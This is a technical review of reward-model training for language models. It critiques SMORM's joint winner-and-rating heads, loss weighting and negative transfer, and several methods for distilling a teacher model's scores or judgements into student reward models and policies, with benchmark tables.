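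A higher winner reward guarantees a higher minimum for the attribute mean, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the winner head can guide the attribute heads. But the mean itself can still be lower. With c at 0.5 and ε at 1, a winner reward of 3 guarantees an attribute mean of at least 0.5, and a winner reward of 1 guarantees at least −0.5. The actual means could be 2.0 for the first response and 3.5 for the second, which satisfies both minimums even though the response with the higher winner reward has the lower mean.

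A bound of this form exists even for two unrelated heads, because the theorem assumes the vectors have limited length, which keeps both scores within fixed ranges. For example, if the attribute mean is always between 0 and 4 and the winner reward between −10 and 10, then r_M ≥ r_S − 10 is always true. The theorem is informative only if ε is small, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure ε.

ε may well be large, because its formula divides by the square root of an eigenvalue that measures how much the pairs' vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. Zhang and colleagues note that the vectors typically have more dimensions than the data's intrinsic rank. When they do, they barely vary in some directions, so the eigenvalue is close to zero and ε is very large.

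The theorem also doesn't show that joint training helps. Its proof holds the vectors fixed and derives the best weights for each head separately, so the same inequality would hold for two heads fitted at different times on a frozen backbone. Zhang and colleagues argue that c becomes zero if nobody trains the attribute heads, leaving an ordinary reward model without the guarantee. But c depends on the vectors, the winners and the ratings, which all exist whether or not anyone trains an attribute head.

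Another step in the proof replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error with a target gap of 1, on the grounds that both losses favour the same direction for the weights. This isn't true in general, because squared error penalises a gap of 5 as too wide, while the Bradley-Terry loss is lower at 5 than at 1.

### From errors in scores to errors in preferences

The lemma connects squared error with pairwise preferences. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than ¼, so an error of x in the reward gap changes the predicted chance of winning by at most x/4. If MSE is the mean squared error of the individual scores, the lemma limits the average error in that chance to

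¼ √(2 · MSE).

The factor of 2 needs a condition that the lemma omits. Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the scores of two responses. The squared error of their gap is

(e_A − e_B)² = e_A² + e_B² − 2 e_A e_B.

This averages to 2 · MSE if the product e_A e_B averages to zero, as it does for uncorrelated errors with no overall bias. It averages to less if the errors usually have the same sign, and to more if they usually have opposite signs. Opposite signs are a realistic possibility, because a model biased towards length overrates the longer response in a pair and underrates the shorter one. With errors of +1 and −1, the MSE is 1 but the gap is wrong by 2, which is more than √(2 · MSE) = √2. The limit ½ √MSE holds for all errors and is about 41% higher than the lemma's.

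The correction changes only a constant, so the lemma's general idea still holds. It is less clear that the lemma is useful for a winner head, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward can raise the MSE by 100 without changing any predicted preference, so a model with accurate preferences can still have a huge MSE.

### Why a second set of labels might reduce error

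The second theorem is that joint training gives both kinds of head a lower squared error than separate training. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Each task adds information about the shared backbone, which reduces the random error in the parameters and therefore in the predictions.

Suppose winners and ratings provide independent estimates of a single number θ, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives winners 80% of the weight and ratings 20%. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either estimate alone.

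Now suppose the ratings measure something that differs from θ by 3. The combined estimate is then wrong by 0.6 on average. Its expected squared error is 0.8 + 0.6² = 1.16, which is worse than using winners alone. With a hundred times as much data of both kinds, the variances would fall to 0.01 for winners alone and 0.008 for the combination, but the mismatch would still add 0.36 to the combination's squared error.

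The theorem rules out this mismatch by assuming that one set of backbone parameters is correct for both tasks. A developer still needs to find out whether verbosity ratings and overall preferences need the same backbone. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attributes correlate positively with overall quality, but the added information is a squared quantity, so an attribute with a negative correlation would contribute just as much.

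The proof also has a technical gap, because it needs to invert the Fisher information matrix, which has no inverse here. Zhang and colleagues write this matrix as a sum with one term per training score. With 40,000 pairs and five ratings for each of 20,000 responses, the sum has fewer than 200,000 terms. Each term covers only one direction in parameter space, which has at least two billion dimensions even for their smallest model, so the matrix is zero in most directions.

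### Adding ratings without adding text

The theorems can't settle whether joint training helps, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The cleanest ones add ratings to text that the model already sees. Zhang and colleagues ran two such comparisons with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. One used UltraFeedback both for ratings and, in a version reduced to winners, for pairs. The other took winners from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs, and ratings from HelpSteer2. In that setup they kept only the rated samples that also appear in Skywork. These are the RewardBench accuracies, in per cent:

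| Data | Model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Winners only | 89.1 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 52.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Joint, winner head | 88.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Joint, average of both | 91.3 | 39.0 | 50.1 | 41.9 | 55.6 |
| Skywork and HelpSteer2 | Winners only | 73.4 | 60.5 | 79.8 | 49.6 | 65.8 |
| Skywork and HelpSteer2 | Joint, winner head | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 55.1 | 69.6 |
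| Skywork and HelpSteer2 | Joint, average of both | 83.5 | 55.5 | 74.5 | 53.6 | 66.8 |

With UltraFeedback, ratings raised the winner head's overall accuracy by 3.5 points. Almost all of this gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.7% to 49.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the ratings appear to have removed a consistent error without teaching the model to recognise correct reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly on both ordinary chat and safety.

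The gain with Skywork and HelpSteer2 is about the same size, 3.8 points, but it is more convincing because all four categories improved and the model started from a more reasonable level.

At these accuracies, the choice of test pairs alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 1 point. The gains are larger than that, but Zhang and colleagues report a single figure for each model and don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The UltraFeedback comparison may also be confounded, because the dataset has four responses to each prompt. If the pairs used only two of them, the attribute heads were trained on extra text.

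Any additional loss might help, whatever its labels contain, by making it harder for the backbone to overfit the winners. Shuffling the ratings among the responses and retraining would test this. If the winner head still improved, the information in the ratings couldn't be the reason. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons don't include this control, so they show that the extra task helped but don't establish whether the information in the ratings was the reason.

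Averaging the winner and attribute heads gave a lower overall score than the winner head alone in both comparisons. With Skywork and HelpSteer2, the average did worse than even the winners-only model on harder chat and safety. On harder chat, it scored 6.6 points below the winner head from the same model, so the average and the winner head must rank at least 6.6% of those pairs differently. The first theorem's link between the winner reward and the attribute mean seems to be loose in practice.

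### What winners add to the attribute heads

Zhang and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, comparing a model trained only on ratings with the attribute mean of a joint model. For this they turned the ratings into winners by combining each response's attribute scores. These are the results for the same 3-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Data | Model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
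|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings only | 55.8 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 51.3 | 49.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Joint, attribute mean | 50.7 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings only | 70.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Joint, attribute mean | 90.2 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 54.4 |

Winners calculated from ratings can't contain information that the ratings lack. The gains of 5.5 and 6.3 points on RewardBench must therefore come from how the model trains on the labels. One likely reason is that regression spends effort on errors that don't affect rankings. For two responses to the same prompt,

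e_A² + e_B² = ½(e_A + e_B)² + ½(e_A − e_B)².

The first part measures the error that the two predictions share, such as when the model rates both responses too high because the prompt looks easy. The second part measures the error in their difference, and only this error can change their order. Regression weights both parts equally, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference.

The baselines are suspiciously weak, though. Both ratings-only models scored about as well as guessing on RewardBench, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same five HelpSteer2 attributes scored 92.4%. Size explains some of that difference, but the small models may also have needed longer training. If so, the pairwise loss may only have helped them learn faster. The gains were also inconsistent. With HelpSteer2, the reasoning score rose by 19.1 points while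 the ordinary chat score fell by 5.1. With UltraFeedback, chat rose by 19.9 points while reasoning fell by 1.2.

Larger gains came from experiments that also added pairs from Unified-Feedback, one of the largest public collections of pairwise preferences. Each cell gives the score of the ratings-only model and then that of the joint model's attribute mean, in per cent:

| Backbone | Ratings | Added pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
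|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | UltraFeedback | 400,000 | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | HelpSteer2 | 40,000 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

The largest RewardBench gain, 13.9 points, came mostly from two categories. Safety rose from 54.3% to 83.6% and ordinary chat from 71.8% to 94.4%, while harder chat and reasoning gained only 1.7 points each. One possible explanation is that the added pairs covered kinds of prompts that HelpSteer2 lacks. Converting HelpSteer2's ratings into winners and training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on all the pairs could separate the effect of joint training from that of extra data.

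In the abstract of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues highlight a 7-billion-parameter model that outperforms a 70-billion-parameter baseline. The scores were 89.0% and 88.8% on RewardBench. The smaller model had 40,000 extra pairs, which also trained a gating network like ArmoRM's. The baseline was an early HelpSteer2 model, 3.6 points below the later one of the same size. (The table of results also shifts one model's scores into the wrong columns, giving the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model an average of 93.7% when its true average is 92.0%.)

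Joint training doesn't require the Bradley-Terry loss. *Robometer* (2026) describes a robot reward model that takes videos as input and predicts how far a task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. A separate output takes two videos together and predicts which one follows the instruction better. Replacing a Bradley-Terry loss with this output raised a measure of reward alignment from 0.862 to 0.948, and the rank correlation for whole videos from 0.325 to 0.655. The preference output can't score a single video, so the rewards have to come from the progress and success outputs. A language reward model built this way would have to get its rewards from its attribute heads, and the comparisons would affect those rewards only by training the shared backbone.

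### What the attribute outputs measure after joint training

Zhang and colleagues used RM-Bench to look more closely at how the attribute heads changed. They compared a model trained only on HelpSteer2 with one that also learned from 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. For each attribute, they subtracted the predicted rating of the bad response from that of the good one and averaged the differences.

| Attribute | Ratings only, same style | Joint, same style | Joint, good response shorter | Joint, good response longer |
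|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

When trained without the pairs, the correctness output didn't distinguish good responses from bad ones on average. In the joint model it favoured good responses by an average of 0.43, and this gap hardly depended on which response was longer. The gaps had a variance of 0.68, so if they are normally distributed, the correctness output alone would rank about 70% of same-style pairs correctly. This is encouraging evidence that the output tracks correctness, though the pairs also added new text to the training data.

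In the published figures, predicted verbosity was unexpectedly higher for shorter responses. The good response's predicted verbosity was 0.33 higher than the other response's when it was the shorter of the two, and 0.30 lower when it was the longer. Either joint training reversed what the verbosity output measures or those figures have the wrong sign. Predicted complexity was higher for the longer responses, as expected.

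Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratings-only model's poor RM-Bench results to errors in its style outputs, which can outweigh small differences in quality. Joint training did reduce these errors, cutting the variance of the complexity gap on same-style pairs from 1.29 to 0.11 and that of the verbosity gap from 0.55 to 0.08. They also argue that longer good responses lose because of a style penalty. That could happen if the model gave verbosity or complexity a negative weight, but a plain mean gives both a positive weight.

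### When winners and ratings pull the backbone in different directions

The response that wins overall can still be worse on a particular attribute. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) calls this a reward conflict, which is lost when a standard Bradley-Terry model reduces everything to one preference. The paper proposes recording a separate win, loss or tie for each attribute. SMORM's separate heads similarly allow a short, correct answer to have a high winner reward and a low verbosity prediction. A vector with thousands of entries has room for six such outputs, so labels that disagree don't necessarily conflict in training.

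Training conflicts arise when an update that improves one task makes another worse. Let g_S and g_M be the gradients of the winner loss and the rating loss with respect to the backbone's parameters. A small step of size η against their weighted sum changes the winner loss by approximately

−η (‖g_S‖² + λ g_S · g_M).

Suppose g_S has length 1, g_M has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, so their dot product is −1.5. The winner loss then rises by 0.5η with λ = 1 but falls by 0.85η with λ = 0.1. Without any ratings, it would fall by η.

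*GTA* (2025) trains language models to classify text using a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss. When the cosine between the two losses' gradients is negative, it treats them as conflicting and keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient. The example above suggests that this test is strict, because gradients with a negative cosine can still improve both tasks if neither is much larger than the other.

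Zhang and colleagues don't report gradient cosines for SMORM, but their results may indicate a conflict between the two objectives. In all three experiments with UltraFeedback's ratings, joint training lowered the attribute mean's accuracy on harder chat. The winners-only models also did worse than the ratings-only models in this category, though the winners-only scores for Gemma and Mistral come from earlier work.

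| Backbone | Ratings only | Winners only | Joint, attribute mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 46.1% | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 50.0% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.1% | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The attribute heads seem to have picked up some of the winner task's weaknesses through the shared backbone. The same pattern didn't appear with HelpSteer2's ratings. With Mistral, the attribute mean improved on harder chat from 60.1% to 61.8%, even though the winners-only model scored 51.7%.

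Researchers call such harm negative transfer. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied it in networks built like SMORM, with a shared module and a separate output module for each task. They showed that joint training can hurt performance when the tasks' data are poorly aligned. Aligning the embedding layers of different tasks raised the average score on five language tasks by 2.35%. SMORM can take pairs and ratings from unrelated sources, which is convenient but allows such mismatches. The same-text experiments avoid mismatched text, but their labels could still be mismatched.

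The amount of data for each task also matters. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) notes that in multilingual models, sharing a network is especially likely to hurt performance on the languages with the most data. SMORM usually has more data on winners than on attribute ratings, so its winner head should gain less from joint training. In all four experiments with added pairs, the winner head improved less over its baseline than the attribute heads did over theirs.

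### Choosing the weight of the ratings

Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 10 in factors of ten, using 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and HelpSteer2. At 0.01, the attribute mean did slightly worse than a ratings-only model. At 10, the winner head did slightly worse than a winners-only model. In all other cases, each beat its baseline, so λ doesn't seem to need precise tuning.

The poorer results at 0.01 and 10 are expected, because in each case the task that suffered had little influence on the backbone. They also limit what the second theorem can explain, since extra information improves an estimate only if the weights match how noisy each source is. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4, weighting both estimates equally would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from winners alone.

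Setting the weight λ to 1 doesn't give the two losses equal influence. Early in training, a reward gap of 0 gives the Bradley-Terry loss a derivative of −0.5, while an attribute head that predicts 0 for a rating of 3 has a derivative of −6. HelpSteer2 has five such heads. The imbalance shrinks as the predictions improve, but it also depends on the rating scale. Rescaling the ratings from 0–4 to 0–1 would divide the squared errors by 16, so a good λ for one dataset may be a poor one for another.

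For contrast, Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on GRM, an earlier method that adds a text-generation loss to the Bradley-Terry loss. GRM's accuracy varied between about 45% and 65% and was always below the winners-only baseline. They conclude that generating text conflicts with scoring it. But in their main comparisons, which use GRM scores copied from the original work, GRM usually beat the baseline. With 40,000 pairs, three of its four versions did so on the Gemma backbone, and all four did on Mistral. The instability may therefore come from how they reran GRM.

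Other methods calculate a weight for each loss during training. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) trains a reward model on several attributes and computes a separate gradient for each, on the grounds that simply summing the gradients can reduce performance when attributes conflict. An older technique, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which reduce both losses at the same rate. A plain sum would reduce the second loss nine times as fast as the first.

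MGDA can give a large weight to a task with a small gradient, even if the model has little left to learn on that task. Scaling every gradient to the same length avoids this, but it treats finished and unfinished tasks alike. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) proposes a compromise for DPO with several preference objectives. It calculates the weights from each gradient divided by its loss, then applies them to the original gradients. The same method could replace λ in SMORM, but this would require computing separate backbone gradients for the winner and rating losses.

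## Learning from a teacher model's scores

SMORM can take its ratings from people or from a larger model, and the larger model is usually much cheaper. But it may be too slow to score every response while a policy trains. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a paper on video models for robots, the teacher needs about 2.8 seconds to score one video. A small student model trained to reproduce the teacher's scores, a method called distillation, needs about 20 milliseconds.

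### Four targets a teacher can supply

Suppose a teacher scores the better of two responses s⁺ and the other s⁻. A student reward model could copy which response won, the probability that it wins, both scores, or only the difference between them. Each target has its own loss:

| What the student copies | Loss |
|---|---|
| Winner | −log σ(d) |
| Win probability p | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) |
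| Score of each response | (r⁺ − s⁺)² + (r⁻ − s⁻)² |
| Score difference | (d − (s⁺ − s⁻))² |

The win probability can be the share of votes a response gets when the teacher judges the same pair many times, or it can be computed from the teacher's scores as σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

A teacher's scale is partly arbitrary. A reworded prompt might add a point to every score, and a developer might ask for scores out of 20 instead of 10. This is how such changes affect the targets for a pair scored 8 and 5:

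| Target | Original | One point added to both | Both scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | First response | First response | First response |
| Win probability | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Scores | 8 and 5 | 9 and 6 | 16 and 10 |
| Score difference | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If a teacher model adds the same constant to its scores for both responses to a prompt, the constant cancels in the score difference and doesn't affect the win probability. A generous annotator's extra point cancels in the same way. But a student trained by regression on the raw scores has to fit the constant. An offset in the student's output head can absorb it if it is the same for every prompt. If it varies between prompts, the student has to predict it from each prompt's text.

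Rescaling the teacher's scores changes the score differences and win probabilities, but not which response wins. A student that fits doubled differences learns doubled rewards, which give the same rankings. However, a policy trained on those rewards will drift further from its starting point unless the developer also doubles the KL penalty. Win probabilities are more sensitive to rescaling. For example, dividing scores of 8 and 5 by 10 lowers the higher-scoring response's win probability from 95% to 57%.

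When a teacher scores several qualities, those with wider scales can dominate the squared error. *RoboAlign-R1* prevents this by rescaling each of its teacher's six scores to run from 0 to 1 before regression.

### A pair scored 8 and 5

For the same pair, the derivative of each loss with respect to the student's reward gap shows which way training moves the gap. Training widens the gap when the derivative is negative.

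| Target | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Win probability of 95% | −0.22 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Score difference of 3 | −4 | 0 | +4 |

All three losses widen a gap of 1. The Bradley-Terry loss also widens a gap of 5 slightly, while squared error on the difference narrows it as strongly as it widened the gap of 1. The loss on the win probability also narrows the gap of 5, but about a hundred times more weakly than squared error, because gaps of 3 and 5 give similar win probabilities (95% and 99%).

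Regression on the difference therefore keeps information about the size of clear wins, which a win probability mostly loses. But it also lets the teacher's mistakes affect training more. If the first response deserved a 6, training still moves the gap towards 3, with a gradient that grows with the distance from 3. By contrast, the derivatives of the winner and win-probability losses never exceed 1 in absolute value.

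Regression on both scores also penalises the error they share, as it did with SMORM's ratings. If the teacher scores two responses 8 and 5 and the student scores them 4 and 1, the student has the right gap, so its loss on the difference is 0, but its loss on the scores is 4² + 4² = 32. Training on the difference avoids this penalty, but the developer can then no longer read a reward of 8 as an 8 on the teacher's scale.

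### How RM-Distiller gets its scores

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student from Alibaba's Qwen family, using either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, a larger Qwen model, as the teacher. In the main experiments, they took 10,000 prompts from Skywork's preference data, generated answers with four small models, and picked two answers to each prompt at random. The teacher scored the two answers together, giving each an overall score from 1 to 10. Ordinary distillation also has the teacher compare both answers but keeps only the winner, so using the scores requires no extra calls to the teacher.

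The student then learns to predict the difference between the teacher's scores using squared error, the same loss that Whitfill and Slocum used to fit amounts of money. This loss replaces the Bradley-Terry loss entirely.

The teacher also creates new pairs. It writes its own answer to the prompt, explains why the rejected answer is worse, and edits the rejected answer as little as possible to match the quality of its own. In an example about getting the last element of a Python list, the rejected answer recommends L[0], which returns the first element, and the edited answer changes only that to L[-1]. The two versions have almost the same length and style, so the student can't use either to tell them apart.

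When the teacher scored such similar answers side by side, it often gave ties or tiny differences. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the rejected answer's earlier score as a fixed anchor. They show the teacher this score and its own editing notes, then ask it to score the edited answer on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, anchored scores gave a RewardBench accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 75.8% for side-by-side scores. Accuracy on harder chat rose from 43.6% to 54.8%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 88.9% to 85.4%.

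The anchored prompt is leading because the teacher has just listed the answer's faults and corrected them. The larger score differences may partly come from the teacher favoring its own edits, and the researchers did not compare the size of these differences with independent ratings. They also discard pairs in which the edit raises the score too little. If they applied the same filter to the side-by-side scores, fewer of those pairs would have remained, and part of the anchored prompt's 2.9-point advantage would come from having more data.

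The filter seems to have a larger effect than the one-point difference between the published averages. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 79.2% with a threshold of 0 and 80.2% with a threshold of 3, but the four category scores at threshold 0 average only 76.9%.

Finally, the student keeps its ability to generate text. It retains the original output layer and learns to predict the teacher's own answers while it learns to score. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the full loss is

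L = 0.6 × (squared error of the gap) + 0.2 × (text-prediction loss) + 0.2 × (KL divergence from the teacher's word probabilities).

The researchers couldn't get GPT-4o's word probabilities, so they dropped the last term for that teacher and raised the first weight to 0.8.

### What the score differences add

Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and added one part of the method at a time. Each cell gives accuracy on RewardBench and then on RM-Bench, in per cent:

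| Training | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 70.3 / 55.9 | 71.8 / 56.7 |
| Score differences instead | 72.7 / 57.3 | 75.7 / 59.5 |
| With edited pairs | 76.8 / 58.8 | 78.7 / 61.5 |
| With text generation | 79.5 / 61.1 | 80.2 / 62.7 |

Score differences alone raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.4 and 3.9 points, about a quarter of the full method's gain with GPT-4o and a little under half with Qwen3-14B. This is the paper's best evidence for finer labels, because the prompts, answers and teacher stayed the same.

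The gains from edited pairs are harder to interpret because the researchers add these pairs to the original ones, so the student also sees more data. The text-generation gains depend on weights chosen with the same benchmarks used to measure those gains. With GPT-4o, a weight of 0.2 raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.8% to 79.5%, but a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 76.0%. With Qwen3-14B, predicting the teacher's text added only 0.2 points, and matching its word probabilities added another 1.3. Still, text generation and scoring can evidently share a backbone, contrary to what the SMORM researchers concluded from their reruns of GRM.

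The paper also compares other ways of using the teacher's scores, again with RewardBench accuracy first and RM-Bench accuracy second:

| Target | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 70.3 / 55.9 | 71.8 / 56.7 |
| Winner, with the score difference as a margin | 70.4 / 56.3 | 72.8 / 60.2 |
| Win probability | 71.6 / 56.8 | 72.5 / 57.9 |
| Score of each response | 74.5 / 55.7 | 74.0 / 58.0 |
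| Score difference | 72.7 / 57.3 | 75.7 / 59.5 |

Every method that used the teacher's scores beat training on the winners alone on RewardBench, but the best method differed between the two teachers. It was regression on each score with GPT-4o, and regression on the difference between scores with Qwen3-14B. Each result comes from a single training run, and the choice of test pairs alone gives each RewardBench figure a standard error of almost a point. The results therefore support using the scores but don't establish which loss is best.

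The ranking of the methods changed again when the researchers used Skywork's original pairs and labels, keeping only pairs where the teacher agreed with the label. With both teachers, the margin loss beat regression on each score (78.6% to 75.2% and 79.9% to 78.4%). The full method reached 83.6% and 84.5%, but on RM-Bench it led the margin loss by less than a point.

Without those labels, the students scored below their teachers on RewardBench and RM-Bench. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B scored 82.4% and 83.9% on RewardBench when used directly as judges, only about 3 or 4 points above their students. The students trailed by more than 6 points on RM-Bench. They did better on IFBench, which tests whether a judge notices when a response breaks instructions. GPT-4o's student scored 57.9% on it, and GPT-4o itself scored 50.8%.

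The researchers also trained policies with 8 billion parameters against the reward models trained with GPT-4o as the teacher, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and two sets of prompts. In all six combinations, the full method's policy had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, than the policy trained with winners only. The difference was 1.9 to 2.7 points after adjusting for length. GPT-4o was also the judge, so policies score higher on this test when their responses match GPT-4o's preferences. In a separate customer-service test, five human experts rated the full method's policy 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for winners only and 3.1 before reinforcement learning.

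### Judging answers by majority vote

A teacher can judge answers without giving scores. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from SMORM's) argues that language models learn mainly to generate text and are unreliable at rating it. Its method has the teacher answer each question many times with low randomness. If more than 70% of the final answers agree, the method uses the shared answer as the label. Otherwise, it treats the question as one the teacher can't solve.

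The student first learns from the teacher's correct solutions, then writes 30 solutions of its own to each question. The method marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the label. A reward model, initialised from the student, learns from these marks through two losses. A pairwise loss trains it to rank the teacher's correct solutions above the student's correct ones, and the student's correct solutions above the student's incorrect ones. A classification loss, with a weight of 0.5, pushes the rewards of correct solutions above 0 and those of incorrect solutions below 0. This gives the rewards a fixed zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine.

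Ranking every correct teacher solution above every correct student solution is questionable. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a student may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But the reward model can also satisfy this ranking by recognising the teacher's style, and RM-Bench identifies the same weakness in earlier benchmarks. The reward model ranked teacher solutions above correct student ones 70–94% of the time, but ranked correct student solutions above incorrect ones only 66–76% of the time.

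Reinforcement learning with this reward improved the students. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, a 1-billion-parameter student went from 61.0% to 64.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 83.0%, compared with the teacher's 81.0%. The method also capped the reward at 0 whenever a solution's final answer differed from the majority answer, so these gains didn't come from the reward model alone.

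The researchers also tested whose solutions the reward model should learn from. The 1-billion-parameter student scored 61.4% without reinforcement learning, 62.9% with a reward model trained on the teacher's solutions, and 64.1% with the full method, which trains the reward model mainly on the student's own. This makes sense because the reward model has to judge the student's solutions during reinforcement learning. The gap between the two reward models is only 16 of 1,319 test problems, though, and the one trained on the teacher's solutions also lacked the pairwise loss.

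*RoboAlign-R1* applies the same idea throughout training. After a set number of policy updates, the teacher scores new videos from the current policy, and the small reward model trains on those scores. The reward model can then adapt as the policy's output changes.

### Copying a reward gap into a policy

A policy can learn from a teacher's rewards without reinforcement learning. DPO treats a policy as a reward model with an implicit reward of β log(π/π₀), where π is the policy's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting policy's probability, and β sets the scale. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the gap given by an explicit reward model. The loss is the squared difference between these two gaps. Matching gaps is enough because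 the true and implicit rewards differ only by an amount that is the same for every response to a prompt.

They proposed this because, when one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows. DPO can keep widening the gap by making the rejected response less likely, even if the preferred response also becomes less likely and the probability moves to text that appears in neither. A teacher's rewards set a finite target for the gap. If that target is 2 and β = 1, the best policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one are e², or about 7.4, times the starting odds.

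The teacher in these experiments learned only from which response won each comparison, so its scores contained no new human judgements. Any benefit comes from turning those wins into finite numerical targets. On a set of helpfulness prompts, judged by Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, distilled policies beat the starting policy 65.6% of the time, while DPO policies beat it 64.2% of the time. The advantage was clearer on summaries whose training labels had an artificial length bias. When the labels favoured the longer summary in half of the pairs or fewer, distillation did significantly better than both DPO and IPO, a more robust variant of DPO.

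Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, add a teacher's value estimates to DPO. A value estimate measures how promising an unfinished response is, and the method adds up its change at every token. The changes in between cancel, leaving the value of the finished response minus the value of the prompt. Both responses have the same prompt, so the method reduces to a margin:

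m = α × (value of the finished preferred response − value of the finished rejected response),

where α is a chosen weight. Kwon and colleagues argue that their term can't change which policy is best, citing a theorem from reinforcement learning. For whole responses, that holds only if all finished responses have the same value. The margin would then be 0 and the teacher would contribute nothing. The method can help only by changing what the student learns to prefer, as any other margin does.

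### Copying a written judgement

Some reward models write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. Reinforcement learning can train these generative reward models by rewarding correct verdicts, but a verdict doesn't show which parts of the critique were sound. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, have a teacher assess every token instead. The student writes the critique, and the training signal for each token is

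a = log q − log p,

where q is the probability the teacher gives that token and p is the student's own probability. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the student gives it 10%, the signal is +1.39 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%, the signal is −2.30. The method is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made.

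Su and colleagues first trained separate teachers for mathematics, programming and safety, because training one model on all three at once produced conflicts like those between winners and ratings in SMORM. Training on safety, for instance, lowered accuracy in mathematics. They then sent each of the student's critiques to the matching teacher. Mathematics accounted for 63% of the tokens and safety for 15%, so the researchers reweighted the tokens to keep mathematics from dominating. With equal target shares, each safety token would count about 2.3 times and each mathematics token about half. Average accuracy on twelve tests was 79.5% with reweighting and 77.6% without it.

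A 7-billion-parameter student trained with on-policy distillation scored 81.3% on the three subjects in RM-Bench, compared with 78.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture of data. On JudgeBench, the scores were 73.1% and 69.0%. The three specialised teachers, each tested on its own subject, averaged 81.3% on RM-Bench and 75.4% on JudgeBench, so the single student matched their average on the first and came within 2.3 percentage points on the second. The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't hold compute constant, because on-policy distillation also requires training the teachers.

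Showing the teachers written criteria, which the student never saw, raised average accuracy by another 1.7 points. The student's judgements also grew from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. These dense signals help a model choose the better of two responses, but they don't give it a numerical reward.

### Which teacher errors reach the student

A student that trains on many pairs averages out a teacher's random errors but learns its consistent ones. Suppose a teacher adds half a point for every 100 words, and the better of two responses is 200 words longer. If the true difference in quality is 2, the teacher's scores differ by 3, though they still pick the correct winner. Training on score differences can therefore teach the student a bias even from pairs whose winner labels are correct. Winner labels still pass on the bias in close pairs, when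 the extra point makes the worse response win.

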